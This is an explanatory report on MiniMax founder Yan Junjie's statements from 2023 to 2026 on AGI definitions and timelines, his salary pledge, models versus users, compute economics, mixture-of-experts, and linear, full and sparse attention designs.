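# Yan Junjie's public statements on AGI, scaling and MiniMax's strategy, 2023 to 2026

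## Who is Yan Junjie, and what does he mean by AGI?

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰) founded the Shanghai company MiniMax, which builds AI models for text, speech, music and video, and he runs it as chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. From the start, the company's stated goal has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people take to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive work. By the end of 2026 Yan had tied both his salary and the company's practice of giving its models away to the arrival of AGI, so it matters what he means by the term and when he expects it.

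His route there began in 2014 with an internship at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning. He had already published dozens of papers on computer vision, and he wanted a company with plenty of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to see how far deep learning could go. 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026) is the fullest written account of a podcast he recorded in autumn 2026. In it, Yan recalls that at the peak he could use a third of Baidu's GPUs, and that he and another intern came third in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, says he worked on speech recognition instead and noticed accuracy rising smoothly as data and computing power grew. He may have done both. The speech version matters more for his later thinking, because he has since told the interviewer Luo Yonghao that a Chinese company found the scaling law in speech recognition around 2014 and then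 did nothing with it.

He then spent more than six years at SenseTime, a computer-vision company, and became one of its youngest vice presidents. According to Turing Post, he watched vision models turn into customer projects and then into maintenance work, while OpenAI's Dota 2 system and its language model GPT-3 persuaded him that something more general could work. (His nickname inside MiniMax, IO, is a character in Dota 2, a video game.) He and a few SenseTime colleagues registered MiniMax in December 2021, though some accounts, including the Global Times interview *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, give 2022.

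In its first year the team built computing infrastructure and trained early language, image and audio models. It also made Glow, an app in which people chatted with virtual companions, mainly to test the models in use. Glow drew several million users, far more than the team expected from an experiment. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its shares rose 109% on the first day. Ten days later, Yan spoke at a symposium chaired by Premier Li Qiang. He was the second founder of an AI model company to do so, after DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng (Geopolitechs, *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*). MiniMax's market value later peaked at more than HK$410 billion (范, 2026, *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*), but the company then lost most of that value.

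### The terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. According to figures Yan gave 杨, MiniMax's M2, released in late 2025, has 230 billion parameters and uses 10 billion at a time. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and companies bill by the token. Scaling means improving a model with more parameters, data and computing power. Post-training comes after the first pass over bulk data, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from feedback. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps. A multimodal model handles several kinds of material,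 such as text, pictures and sound.

When Yan says "open source", he usually means publishing a model's parameters so that others can run and modify it, which specialists call open weights. A company can do that while keeping its training data and much of its code to itself, as the notes to *Invest in Progress*, the podcast of the investment trust Scottish Mortgage, point out. The *Glossary of Technical Terms* in MiniMax's listing document instead defines "open-source" in the ordinary software sense, as publishing source code.

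### What is on record

The record starts late. A search in Chinese for interviews that Yan gave in 2023 turned up none (which doesn't prove that he gave none). His accounts of 2023 and earlier are therefore recollection, from a founder who knew by then how things had turned out. The main statements since are these:

- **July 2024.** Remarks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each summer in Shanghai. These survive in press reports.
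- **January 2025.** A long interview with LatePost, a Chinese business publication, which printed it as questions and answers. English versions are translations.
- **July 2025.** A keynote at WAIC, for which MiniMax (2025) published an English transcript.
- **December 2025.** A recorded conversation in Chinese with Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur turned interviewer. English readers mostly meet it as scattered translated quotations.
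- **January 2026.** The Global Times interview, a full question-and-answer text in Chinese.
- **July 2026.** A memo to staff. The reporter Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*, quoted from it, and a company executive then posted the whole text on X, according to The Next Web's *MiniMax’s CEO won’t take a salary until AGI*.
- **Autumn 2026.** The *Invest in Progress* podcast, 53 minutes in English.
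- **6 December 2026.** A speech at MiniMax's partner day, known from a short Securities Times report that 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026) carried.

Lesser sources include the company's results call in March 2026, on which Yan spoke, and a State Council Information Office briefing in late May, where he took questions. Futu has a transcript of the call, with a notice that the Chinese prevails wherever the live interpretation differs. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) mentions the briefing.

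*MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (杨, 2026), a report for the site DoNews, calls the podcast Yan's first in English. The detailed written accounts of it are in Chinese, so apart from a few phrases in the episode notes, English readers get his words translated back from Chinese. The interviewer, Lawrence Burns, is an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, which bought MiniMax shares at the listing. Burns pressed Yan on profits and on the gap with American models, but a shareholder's podcast is a friendly setting. Turing Post's profile also needs care, because it often gives no source for its many vivid quotations from Yan.

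### Two tests for AGI

Yan has given two criteria for AGI, about a year apart, and they don't measure the same thing.

Under the December 2025 definition, a general intelligence has to take in and produce language, images, sound and video, much as a person does. Turing Post quotes him making a similar point and adding that AGI "must serve ordinary people, including the elderly and children". This view goes back to his grandfather, who wanted to write a memoir but couldn't type and had trouble putting decades of memories into order on his own. Yan thought AI should be able to help, but the AI of the time couldn't, because companies were selling image and speech recognition to other companies. "General", in this sense, means useful to anyone for whatever they need.

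This was close to the company's own view. Mars Xue, a MiniMax vice president, said at Fudan University that the company had from its first day defined AGI as an agent able to pass "generalized Turing Tests". The original Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Xue (2026, *SHF2026|Mars Xue*) explained that the generalised kind covers every medium people use to interact, and that this is why MiniMax built language, video and audio models side by side from the start.

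In the autumn 2026 podcast, Yan gave a different answer. He said AGI will have arrived when AI can develop new theories and when scientific breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI", as quoted by Scottish Mortgage. This definition doesn't require AI to work across different media, so a system limited to text and symbols could qualify. An assistant that could talk, draw and make films fluently would not qualify if it had never had an original scientific idea.

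The autumn test is harder to meet than the common definition in one way and easier in another. Very few people ever produce a new scientific theory, so an AI could match almost everyone at almost everything and still not be AGI by this test. An AI could also transform science while remaining poor at plenty of work that ordinary people do well, in which case it would pass the test but not meet the common definition. The test describes something observable in principle, but applying "mostly" requires a way to count breakthroughs and decide how far each depended on AI, and Yan has offered none. The test also describes the state of science as a whole, to which many laboratories contribute, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular company has built AGI.

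The two are connected through a five-level scale that Xue described: casual conversation (L1), reasoning (L2), agents that plan and finish tasks (L3), innovation (L4), and running a complex organisation (L5). Yan's autumn criterion corresponds to about L4. He had used the same scale on the March results call, where, as GMT8 Press' *MiniMax founder* (2026) reported, he said that AI programming still had room to advance to L4 and L5. The scientific test therefore takes one level of a scheme the company already had and makes it the definition of AGI, which leaves L5 either beyond AGI or irrelevant to it.

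### When he expects it

Yan has been more careful about predicting when AGI will arrive than some of the headlines about him. He now recalls that when he founded MiniMax, he was sure AGI was worth working on but did not know when it would come. ChatGPT convinced him that infrastructure, data and model size would all have to grow further and faster than he had planned. As 字母榜 reports it, he gave no year for AGI either before or after that change.

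At WAIC in July 2025, Yan told the audience, "We believe AGI will become a reality", according to MiniMax's transcript. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) uses the firmer phrase "bound to be achieved". But in the next sentence of MiniMax's transcript, Yan says "If AGI is achieved", so the exact wording is weak evidence of how certain he was. Neither version gives a date. He also described a way progress could speed up, in which MiniMax's models help to build better ones as they improve. He said AI was by then supporting or generating over 70% of the company's code and 90% of its data analysis.

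By January 2026, Yan was predicting that this mechanism would be the next big step. When the Global Times asked where the next breakthrough would come, he named the "AI researcher", an AI that does AI research, and said its ingredients included exploration without human direction, larger-scale reinforcement learning, and self-directed learning. He added that some people in the industry expect upheaval in 2027. In a subheading, the newspaper stated as fact that disruptive development will occur in 2027. But Yan didn't say he shared the expectation, and "upheaval" is a looser word than AGI.

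Yan's own predictions have covered shorter periods and narrower areas. On the March call, he said he expected AI in programming to progress from assistant to colleague during 2026, and perhaps as far as innovative discovery. Xue went further, telling the Fudan audience that models had passed a "self-recursive" threshold in coding at the end of 2025 and that office work would follow in the next one or two years. That is the clearest timetable anyone at MiniMax has given, but it comes from a vice president and covers only coding and office work.

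Yan's remarks on the autumn podcast read almost like a step back. He said that Chinese and American models were both at an early stage on the road to AGI, and that the next step for agents was to set their own goals over long tasks and check their own results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "welcome to the AGI era", as 范 reported. Either Yan thought Brockman was wrong about the technology or the two were using the word differently, and given Yan's autumn criterion, the difference in usage would be enough to explain the disagreement. At the partner day in December, Yan said that M4, a new MiniMax model, had scored only 50 in the company's internal evaluation and that stronger versions should follow. The report of that speech contains nothing about when AGI will come.

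### The memo of July 2026

Yan made his best-known promise about AGI in a memo to staff on 10 July 2026. He wrote that from that day he would take no more pay from MiniMax "until the day we achieve AGI", as Shen quotes him. He also wrote that he was committing all his time, energy and resources to the mission, and that MiniMax would hold to it despite "external noise" and market swings.

He also promised to give away some of his own shares. Shares equal to 4% of the company would go to staff who stayed long term, spread over four years, and another 1% would endow a fund for open-source developers. Reports differ on what these are percentages of. The Next Web refers at one point to 5% of his stake, and The Standard's *MiniMax's CEO forgoes salary until AGI as shares dive 16 percent* describes the fund as 1% of his shares. Shen, who saw the memo, describes both as percentages of the company's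 total equity, which would make them much larger. With the company at about a fifth of its peak value, 5% of it is worth roughly HK$4 billion, or US$500 million.

The memo went out on a Friday, when MiniMax's share price stood about 80% below its peak. The shares had dropped nearly 18% on the Thursday and fell again that day, after the six-month period in which early backers could not sell ended. The company had struggled to win over developers with its flagship M3 model, released in early June, and had halved the price of its most advanced model a week after launch. The same day, MiniMax announced that it was raising HK$16.04 billion (about US$2 billion) by selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, close to 10% below the previous day's price, and HK$6.5 billion of bonds convertible into shares.

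The Next Web called the salary pledge largely symbolic, because a founder's wealth is in shares rather than salary. It saw the share transfer as the real commitment, which also helps keep staff whom rivals want to hire. That seems right, because the share promise has a set size and a four-year schedule, and anyone can check in 2030 whether he kept it.

Nobody can check when Yan's salary promise ends, because he doesn't say what would count as AGI in any of the reports of the memo. Under the common definition, his pay would resume when AI can match people at everything, whereas by Brockman's account the AGI era had begun within two months. The test from the podcast came some months after the memo, and no report says that Yan linked the two.

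It is also unclear who "we" refers to in "the day we achieve AGI". Shen and The Standard both take it to mean MiniMax. But Yan had told WAIC a year earlier that AGI "won't come from one company alone", and his autumn criterion concerns science as a whole. If most breakthroughs came to depend on AI, but mainly on Anthropic's or Google's, one could argue either way about whether that day had arrived, and Yan would have to settle it.

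So the pledge works as a statement of loyalty to a goal, made to employees who were worried that week with good reason. It shouldn't count as evidence about his timeline for AGI, because a founder who expected AGI in two years would give up little by making it, and so would one who expected it in twenty if his shares had already made him rich.

### What he has said about danger

Yan says nothing about the safety of advanced AI, or how governments should regulate it, in the WAIC 2025 transcript, the Global Times interview or the published accounts of the memo, the podcast and the partner day. When he used the word "alignment" at WAIC, he meant the different aims that companies train their models towards, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, rather than what safety researchers mean by it, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend. He gave the variety of aims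 as a reason why no single firm would monopolise AI.

Yan comes closest to a view on risk in his worry about monopoly. He holds that AGI is too important to belong to one company or country, which is a concern about who controls the technology and leaves open whether anyone can. He has also remarked that successful models frighten their makers beforehand. The remark alone doesn't show whether the makers fear what the model could do or simply fear staking a great deal of money on an untried design.

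Yan's silence on safety is partly due to his interviewers' choice of topics. The Global Times asked him about bubbles, talent and competition with America but never about safety, and the podcast's published chapter list has no chapter on safety or regulation. But Yan chose the subjects of his keynote and memo himself, and he has had occasions to discuss safety. Turing Post notes that Talkie, MiniMax's companion-chat app, disappeared from the American App Store for a time in late 2024, and that a year later Chinese regulators announced stricter oversight of chatbots over content such as suicide and gambling.

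Yan's silence on safety isn't simply how heads of Chinese laboratories talk. In the same week as his memo, Tang Jie, the founder of the rival company Zhipu, also wrote to staff about putting AGI research ahead of short-term revenue. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists "extreme safety governance" among Tang's four technical priorities and says that he singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. The letter doesn't show that Zhipu's models are any safer, but Tang thought safety belonged in a message to staff about AGI, and the published accounts of Yan's memo don't mention it.

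## Does he think better models or more users drive progress?

Since January 2025, Yan has said that better models, rather than more users, drive progress. Before that he gave users a larger role, and since then he has had trouble running MiniMax according to his new view. In December 2026 he attributed the poor showing of the company's M3 model to having only one department working on language models at the time.

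### Error rates and a killer app

At WAIC in July 2024, Yan said that Chinese models had error rates of about 60–70%, compared with 30–40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. According to TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax*, he thought reducing errors was the most important problem for large models. He hoped that better training and new network designs would cut the rate to single digits within six months to a year, so that models could properly help people with their work.

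Nobody can check those percentages, because the report names no benchmark or set of tasks, and the same model can have an error rate of 5% or 95% depending on the questions. The deadline was definite, and it fell between January and July 2025. In January 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-01, which KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) describes as level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several mainstream evaluations. If so, one Chinese company had closed most of the gap in about six months. MiniMax-01's error rate probably wasn't near single digits on Yan's scale, though. Unless GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, a model level with it would still be wrong a third of the time.

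Yan was also pleased about the price war that DeepSeek had set off that May, when it cut the price of its V2 model to as little as RMB 1 per million tokens. He said lower prices would bring in more users and keep them longer, which would create more value and help companies find better business models. The only link he drew between model quality and user numbers was that a model that made fewer errors would keep more users, because errors put people off. He didn't say that more users would improve the models. His main goal was to improve MiniMax's text models.

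Still, he told TMTPost that how well a company "tangoes with users" was part of the essence of the business. The World Economic Forum's undated profile of MiniMax goes further, describing the company as "co-creating intelligence with users" and as using many kinds of application to improve user feedback. This suggests that MiniMax expects its users to help build the model.

Yan did not expect AI to produce anything like WeChat or TikTok soon. He said a mass-market "killer app" might take around three years, and then that it was "at least three years" away. The headline left out "at least". His wording implies that no such app will appear before July 2027, so an earlier one would prove the forecast wrong, but it can't be confirmed until then.

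ChatGPT was already famous when he spoke, so he evidently didn't consider it a counterexample. OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in early 2026, is a better candidate. Xue compared its arrival to an earthquake, but also said that people who ran it on the most expensive models got bills of $500 to $1,000 within two or three days, and that cheaper models such as MiniMax's would make it affordable for everyone.

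### The "massive misconception"

Yan had left this question open, but in the LatePost interview of January 2025 he said that the Chinese AI industry had for two years had a "massive misconception", the belief that "more users equals faster model improvement". As a result, he said, companies were spending enormous sums on user traffic. KrASIA reported that China's ten biggest AI apps had run more than 6.25 million advertisements, at an estimated cost of RMB 1.5 billion (US$210 million).

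The belief makes sense for an internet company. More users produce more data, the data improve the recommendations, and better recommendations keep users and attract more, who produce still more data. Paying for the first million users can therefore be worthwhile even at a loss. Xue described this loop at Fudan in 2026 and said that it doesn't carry over to large general-purpose models, where "traffic is no longer that relevant". Their capability rises noticeably every three to six months, and each rise makes some new task possible, which attracts users. On this view, advertising brings users in earlier but doesn't speed up the next improvement, and the money could have gone into training.

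Xue's best example is image generation. People used to think a better image model meant higher resolution and more attractive pictures. Then Google released Nano Banana, which could understand what was in a picture, including the writing, and people began to make presentation slides with image models. Feedback from users who wanted prettier pictures would probably not have led to this. Xue spoke more than a year after Yan and may not argue the point exactly as Yan would, but they reach the same conclusion.

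That January, Yan also said MiniMax needed a technology brand because "the greatest driver of this industry is technological evolution". MiniMax released its first open-weight models the same month.

### The case for users

There is a decent case against his view. People who use a product show its makers where it fails, and their corrections can become training material. They also form habits, so they may stay when a rival's model is slightly better, which gives the company time to catch up. Some also pay, which matters because training is expensive.

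MiniMax is an awkward company from which to argue that better models, rather than more users, drive progress. By December 2024, a month before the interview, its Talkie app reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users, and KrASIA thought it might be the largest AI content platform in the world. The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone* says that Olive Song, who works on reinforcement learning at MiniMax, described how her team trains its M-series models with "tight product feedback loops".

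Much of this is compatible with what Yan said, because he denied only that more users mean faster improvement. A product with few users can still provide useful feedback. A coding model, for example, can learn from tasks where the program either works or doesn't, and a few hundred demanding programmers may supply more such tasks than 30 million people chatting with virtual companions.

The point about money is harder for Yan to answer. If revenue from apps helps pay for training, then more users do lead to better models. His argument then holds only for users who cost more to attract than they bring in, which is a narrower claim than saying that users don't matter. Bought traffic, which was his target, may well fit that description.

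By December 2025 he was putting it more strongly, calling daily active users a "vanity metric" and saying that the model was the real product and the app a channel for getting it to people. He said that growth through technology and growth through marketing could not coexist in one company, and that MiniMax had lost managers over the choice. That is some evidence that he meant it, since losing managers hurts a company. But the claim that the two can't coexist goes well beyond what he said in January. They would certainly compete for money and influence, but plenty of technology companies do serious research and advertise heavily.

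Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, saw Yan differently, as someone heading straight for commercialisation. Zhang was a competitor, but his view was understandable. TMTPost reported that in mid-2024 MiniMax already had consumer apps such as Xingye and Hailuo AI and more than 30,000 business clients. Outsiders mostly see the apps a company depends on for income, even if its founder believes that the model comes first.

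### From the listing to M3

In January 2026 Yan told the Global Times that "the real product is the model itself", because text, video and speech are all ways of giving people intelligence. He also listed three principles that he said the company had held since its first day: serve users directly, be international, and let technology drive the business. When the newspaper asked about a bubble, he cited MiniMax's 212 million users as proof that demand for AI was real. That figure is cumulative, so it includes people who tried a product once and left, and by Yan's own standard it should be more of a vanity metric than a count of daily users. He didn't contradict himself, because he was using the figure to show demand rather than to explain progress, but he evidently still found a large user count useful.

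On the March results call, Yan said MiniMax was turning from a model company into a platform company. In Longport's summary, he said a platform's value equals the density of its intelligence multiplied by its token throughput. By this formula, even a very good model is worth nothing if nobody runs it. But the formula counts tokens rather than people, and one programmer who runs agents all day may use more tokens than many people chatting. The measure also suited MiniMax at the time, because daily token use of its M2 models in February was more than six times the December level.

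MiniMax released M3 on 1 June, and at the partner day on 6 December Yan called it "very bad". He explained that one department had been building language models during work on M3, when the whole company should have been. He said M4 had put the company back at the front of Chinese open models because MiniMax had grasped something simple: "We are first of all a large-model company" (陈, 2026, *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利*).

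凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) has the most detailed account of what followed. Yan said the entire company had spent five months pursuing a single goal, pushing intelligence further. MiniMax redivided the work among its teams, rebuilt its training systems and changed how it used its computing power. Yan said that "founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for founders running their companies hands-on, should apply to the whole company rather than to one person. He also said that how an AI company organises itself is part of its ability to scale.

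This is a striking admission because Yan had been saying since January 2025 that models drive everything. If he is right about M3, MiniMax spent well over a year after the LatePost interview with most of its departments working on something other than language models. The company was also building video and speech models, which its original idea of AGI required, so those departments weren't necessarily chasing users. Yan had already put models before users, and he seems to have learned from M3 that the language model has to come before the other models.

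### M4 and the score of 50

It's hard to tell how much the reorganisation helped. Yan said the design of M4 began a year earlier, which would be about six months before M3's release. M4 also has 2.74 trillion parameters, about twelve times as many as M2, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The Securities Times's *直击MiniMax伙伴日* (2026) reports Yan's view that a base model must be large enough before it can solve more complex and valuable problems, such as drug development and robot control. A much bigger model might have beaten M3 without any reorganisation.

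The whole company also can't have done just one thing for five months. MiniMax released the weights of H3, a video model, about four months before the partner day, and H3 had since passed 200 million downloads. Yan spent a good part of his speech on it. He called the next generation of video models the "visual expression layer" of intelligence. That lets him count video as part of the single goal, but it makes the goal much broader.

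Yan said M4 was probably the best model in China. In the company's own tests, it beat other Chinese and open models on most of the tasks covered, including programming, finance and chip design, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. M4 had been out for three days when Yan spoke, and 凤凰网科技 cautioned that outside evaluations, developers' loyalty and revenue from business customers would still have to confirm its lead.

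Yan said MiniMax internally gave M4 a score of only 50. 第一财经's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026) gives his reason, that M4 is "a small starting point" for further progress. The Securities Times gives a more concrete reason, that reinforcement learning used only 20% of the company's computing power, and reports that the team wants to raise that to 50% for the next version. Yan didn't explain what a score of 100 would mean, so the 50 is as hard to check as his error rates from 2024, and it mainly leads customers and investors to expect something better.

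Even the 20% figure is uncertain. According to MiniMax's figures in 凤凰网科技, reinforcement learning took 20% as much computing power as pre-training, the first pass over bulk data, which would make it about a sixth of the two combined. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together took 30–40% of the computing power for M4's whole development. The plan to raise reinforcement learning's share to 50% is clear enough on any of these figures, since it would then use as much computing power as everything else combined.

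Yan also said that MiniMax had become an "AI-native infrastructure company" as well as a model company. In 凤凰网科技's fuller quotation, the infrastructure serves MiniMax's own work, so this does not seem to be another change of identity after the "platform company" of March. The infrastructure includes storage, clusters that combine different kinds of chip, and closed environments (sandboxes) where agents can run code safely. The same report says that the company rebuilt almost 80% of its infrastructure in a year, while the Securities Times instead says that it built 80% of it independently.

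Yan also introduced a newer idea in the speech, that specialists should move on from preparing data to working on the model itself. He said the "flywheel" of progress turns very fast when they do. MiniMax trained 28 expert models, each for a particular field, and combined their abilities in M4. Early versions of M4 also prepared data and monitored training. This use of models to improve themselves and their successors took about 15% of the computing power for post-training research.

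Yan still paid attention to ordinary users. He said some had complained that M4 was good but too expensive, and his answer was a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. 陈 reports that MiniMax had been working on one for several months, although Xue had called the product layer "quite thin".

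## Can a company with less computing power keep up, and will AI get cheaper?

Putting models before users is expensive because better models generally need more computing power. MiniMax has far less of it than OpenAI or Google, but Yan has argued since 2025 that good design can make up for much of the shortage and that AI will become far cheaper to run. Events in 2026 have supported his claim about cost much better than his claim about design.

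### Who found the scaling law?

Yan believes in simple methods that keep improving with more data and computing power. On the autumn 2026 podcast, according to 字母榜, he gave two rules for research at MiniMax: keep the model design and infrastructure as simple as possible, and build the infrastructure in-house even if that delays products. On the August results call, which 第一财经 reported, he said he saw no end yet to the gains from language models. He expected companies to compete by defining the right problem, choosing a method that works and then scaling it.

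Yan traces the scaling law to China. He told Luo Yonghao that a company had found it around 2014, evidently Baidu, where Yan was an intern that year. Published evidence supports the claim about the company but not the date. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models on larger and larger shares of the same data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to m^b, where m is the amount of training data and b is a negative number that sets how steeply error falls. In translation, b was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%.

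The earliest Baidu result they cite is a speech recognition paper from 2016. They also cite work from outside Baidu, including a theoretical prediction from 1992 and a language experiment from 2001. Baidu's researchers may well have noticed the pattern in 2014, when Yan was there, but that claim rests on his memory.

His complaint that the company did nothing with the discovery is a little unfair, since the 2017 study used about 50 years of GPU time. OpenAI did far more with it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there published power laws for language models that covered model size and computing power as well as data. By 2023, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A month after talking to Luo, Yan told the Global Times that the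 field's most important discoveries, including the scaling law, came from abroad. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he gives the credit to whoever acted on the law.

In the Baidu study, Hestness and colleagues found that a better model design lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper. On the translation curve, a design that cuts errors by 10% is worth about as much as having 2.3 times the data. That is a big help to a company short of resources, but a richer company can adopt the same design and have the extra data as well.

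### The argument at WAIC

Yan made his fullest case for smaller companies at WAIC in July 2025. According to MiniMax's transcript, he began by saying that people won't use a model that runs too slowly, so developers have to balance the number of parameters against intelligence. He said models used to double in size roughly every 18 months, about as fast as chips improved, but had hardly grown over the previous year and a half, even though companies had more computing power.

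He then said that much of the extra computing power used in training went into research. A single model cost about as much to train as before, and companies were using the surplus to try out ideas. Success in research also depends on well-designed experiments, a strong team and original thinking, and a company can improve all of these without buying chips. Yan concluded that the gap between companies with more and less computing power was narrowing.

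That conclusion doesn't follow from the rest. If the surplus goes into experiments, the richer laboratory can run more of them, and it can hire good experimenters too. The gap narrows only if extra experiments soon stop being useful, or if good ideas are scarcer than chips. Yan may believe both, but he didn't argue for either in the speech.

He also said that the cost of inference for leading models had fallen tenfold in a year and could fall tenfold again in the next year or two. But he didn't promise smaller bills. He said a chatbot conversation had used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while a single agent task could now use millions.

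Suppose the chat uses 3,000 tokens and the agent task 3 million, which are illustrative values for his "few thousand" and "millions". In January 2025, *MiniMax-01 is Now Open-Source* (MiniMax, 2025) listed a price of US$1.10 per million output tokens. If every token cost that much, the chat would cost about a third of a cent and the agent task US$3.30, a thousand times as much. A tenfold price cut would bring the agent task down to 33 cents, still 100 times the original price of the chat. It would take three such cuts to bring the task down to what the chat cost at the start. But the agent may do an afternoon's work for 33 cents, which can still be a very good deal for the user.

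### How the argument fared in 2026

Model sizes started growing again within a year. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. MiniMax's M4 followed in December. It was almost the same size as Kimi K3 and six times as large as MiniMax-01. By then Yan was defending large base models.

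His point about speed holds up better, because of a design called mixture of experts. According to People's Daily (2025), in *大模型“上海队”进入丰产阶段*, MiniMax adopted it in the second half of 2023, when most Chinese rivals still favoured dense models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks (the "experts"), and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2 has 256 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them at a time. M2 therefore uses only about 4% of its parameters on any one token. These experts are parts of one network, unlike the separately trained expert models that went into M4.

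The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. MiniMax-01 used 45.9 billion at a time, and M4 uses only 1.4 times as many, although it is six times as large overall. So the limit Yan described applies to the active parameters, and developers have found a way to increase the total. The total still costs money, because all the parameters have to be held in memory even when most are idle.

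Yan seems to have been wrong to expect that training a single model wouldn't cost much more, at least for the leading laboratories. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z said in August 2026 that training a frontier model costs US$3 billion to US$5 billion, as 董 reported in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. Casado was promoting a new fund for AI infrastructure, so he had a reason to stress the expense. But even his low figure is about ten times the US$296.9 million that MiniMax spent on all its research and development in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

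Yan was right about where the surplus goes. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that the big laboratories are moving computing power from serving customers to developing their next models. But he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the gap in computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone for the next one. He estimates that the two companies took about a third of the computing power that came online in 2026 and will take 70–80% of new capacity by 2028, figures that 许 summarised in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. The 2028 figure is one analyst's forecast, but the 2026 share is already hard to reconcile with a narrowing gap.

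In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had come close to the leading models in quality with less computing power, which Yan had said good research could achieve.

His forecast about inference has been the most accurate. Dylan Patel says his firm's daily benchmark, InferenceX, shows the cost of a given quality of output falling about 60-fold a year, as reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. At that rate, the agent task in the example above would cost as little as the original chat after about 20 months. This comparison makes Yan's forecast look somewhat better than it was, because he was talking about leading models, and models of a given quality don't remain leading for long.

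Computing power is still scarce even though tokens have become cheaper. Dylan Patel expects this to continue because better models create new uses faster than companies can add chips. Ben Horowitz of a16z said in the same discussion as Casado that demand for tokens might grow by nearly 1,000% a year, or almost elevenfold. At that rate, total spending would rise slightly even if prices fell tenfold every year.

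### Linear, full and sparse attention

Mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token, but long texts still require a lot of computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In ordinary "full" attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length, and ten times the text takes a hundred times the work. Agents make this worse because they accumulate long records of what they have done. MiniMax has changed its mind twice about how to handle the problem.

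MiniMax's first approach was linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of going back over every earlier token, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. MiniMax-01 used it in seven of every eight layers and kept full attention in the eighth. The reasoning model M1 had the same design, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model needs about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens.

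MiniMax then went back to full attention in every layer for M2. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The mixed design had looked just as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team made new measures for this weakness and worked on the design until it seemed to catch up, but nobody knew whether the measures would still be meaningful for a bigger model. Linear attention was also more sensitive to numerical precision, and its software was less mature.

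MiniMax had also tried to reduce M2's computation with sliding window attention, in which some layers use only the most recent tokens. The results in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* show how easy it is to miss a problem. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, the sliding window version scored 85.6 and full attention scored 85.5. On a test that involves finding the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, the sliding window version scored 72 and full attention scored 90.

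Sun's account complicates what Yan had told WAIC a few months earlier, because although good design does replace hardware, finding out which designs are good takes a lot of it. Sun wrote that as tasks get harder, the computing power required for a statistically clear result "grows astronomically", and that many problems show up only at scale. He saw the irony, since the research was meant to save computing power. Researchers at Forethought make a similar point in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. They argue that advances such as mixture of experts help only in large models, which is a handicap for anyone with a small budget for experiments.

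M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention, which is meant to process only the parts of the earlier text that matter. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides this text into blocks of 128 tokens. The model scores every block with a small component that needs little compute, then selects 16, always including the one that contains the current token. It applies ordinary attention only to those blocks, so it attends to at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is.

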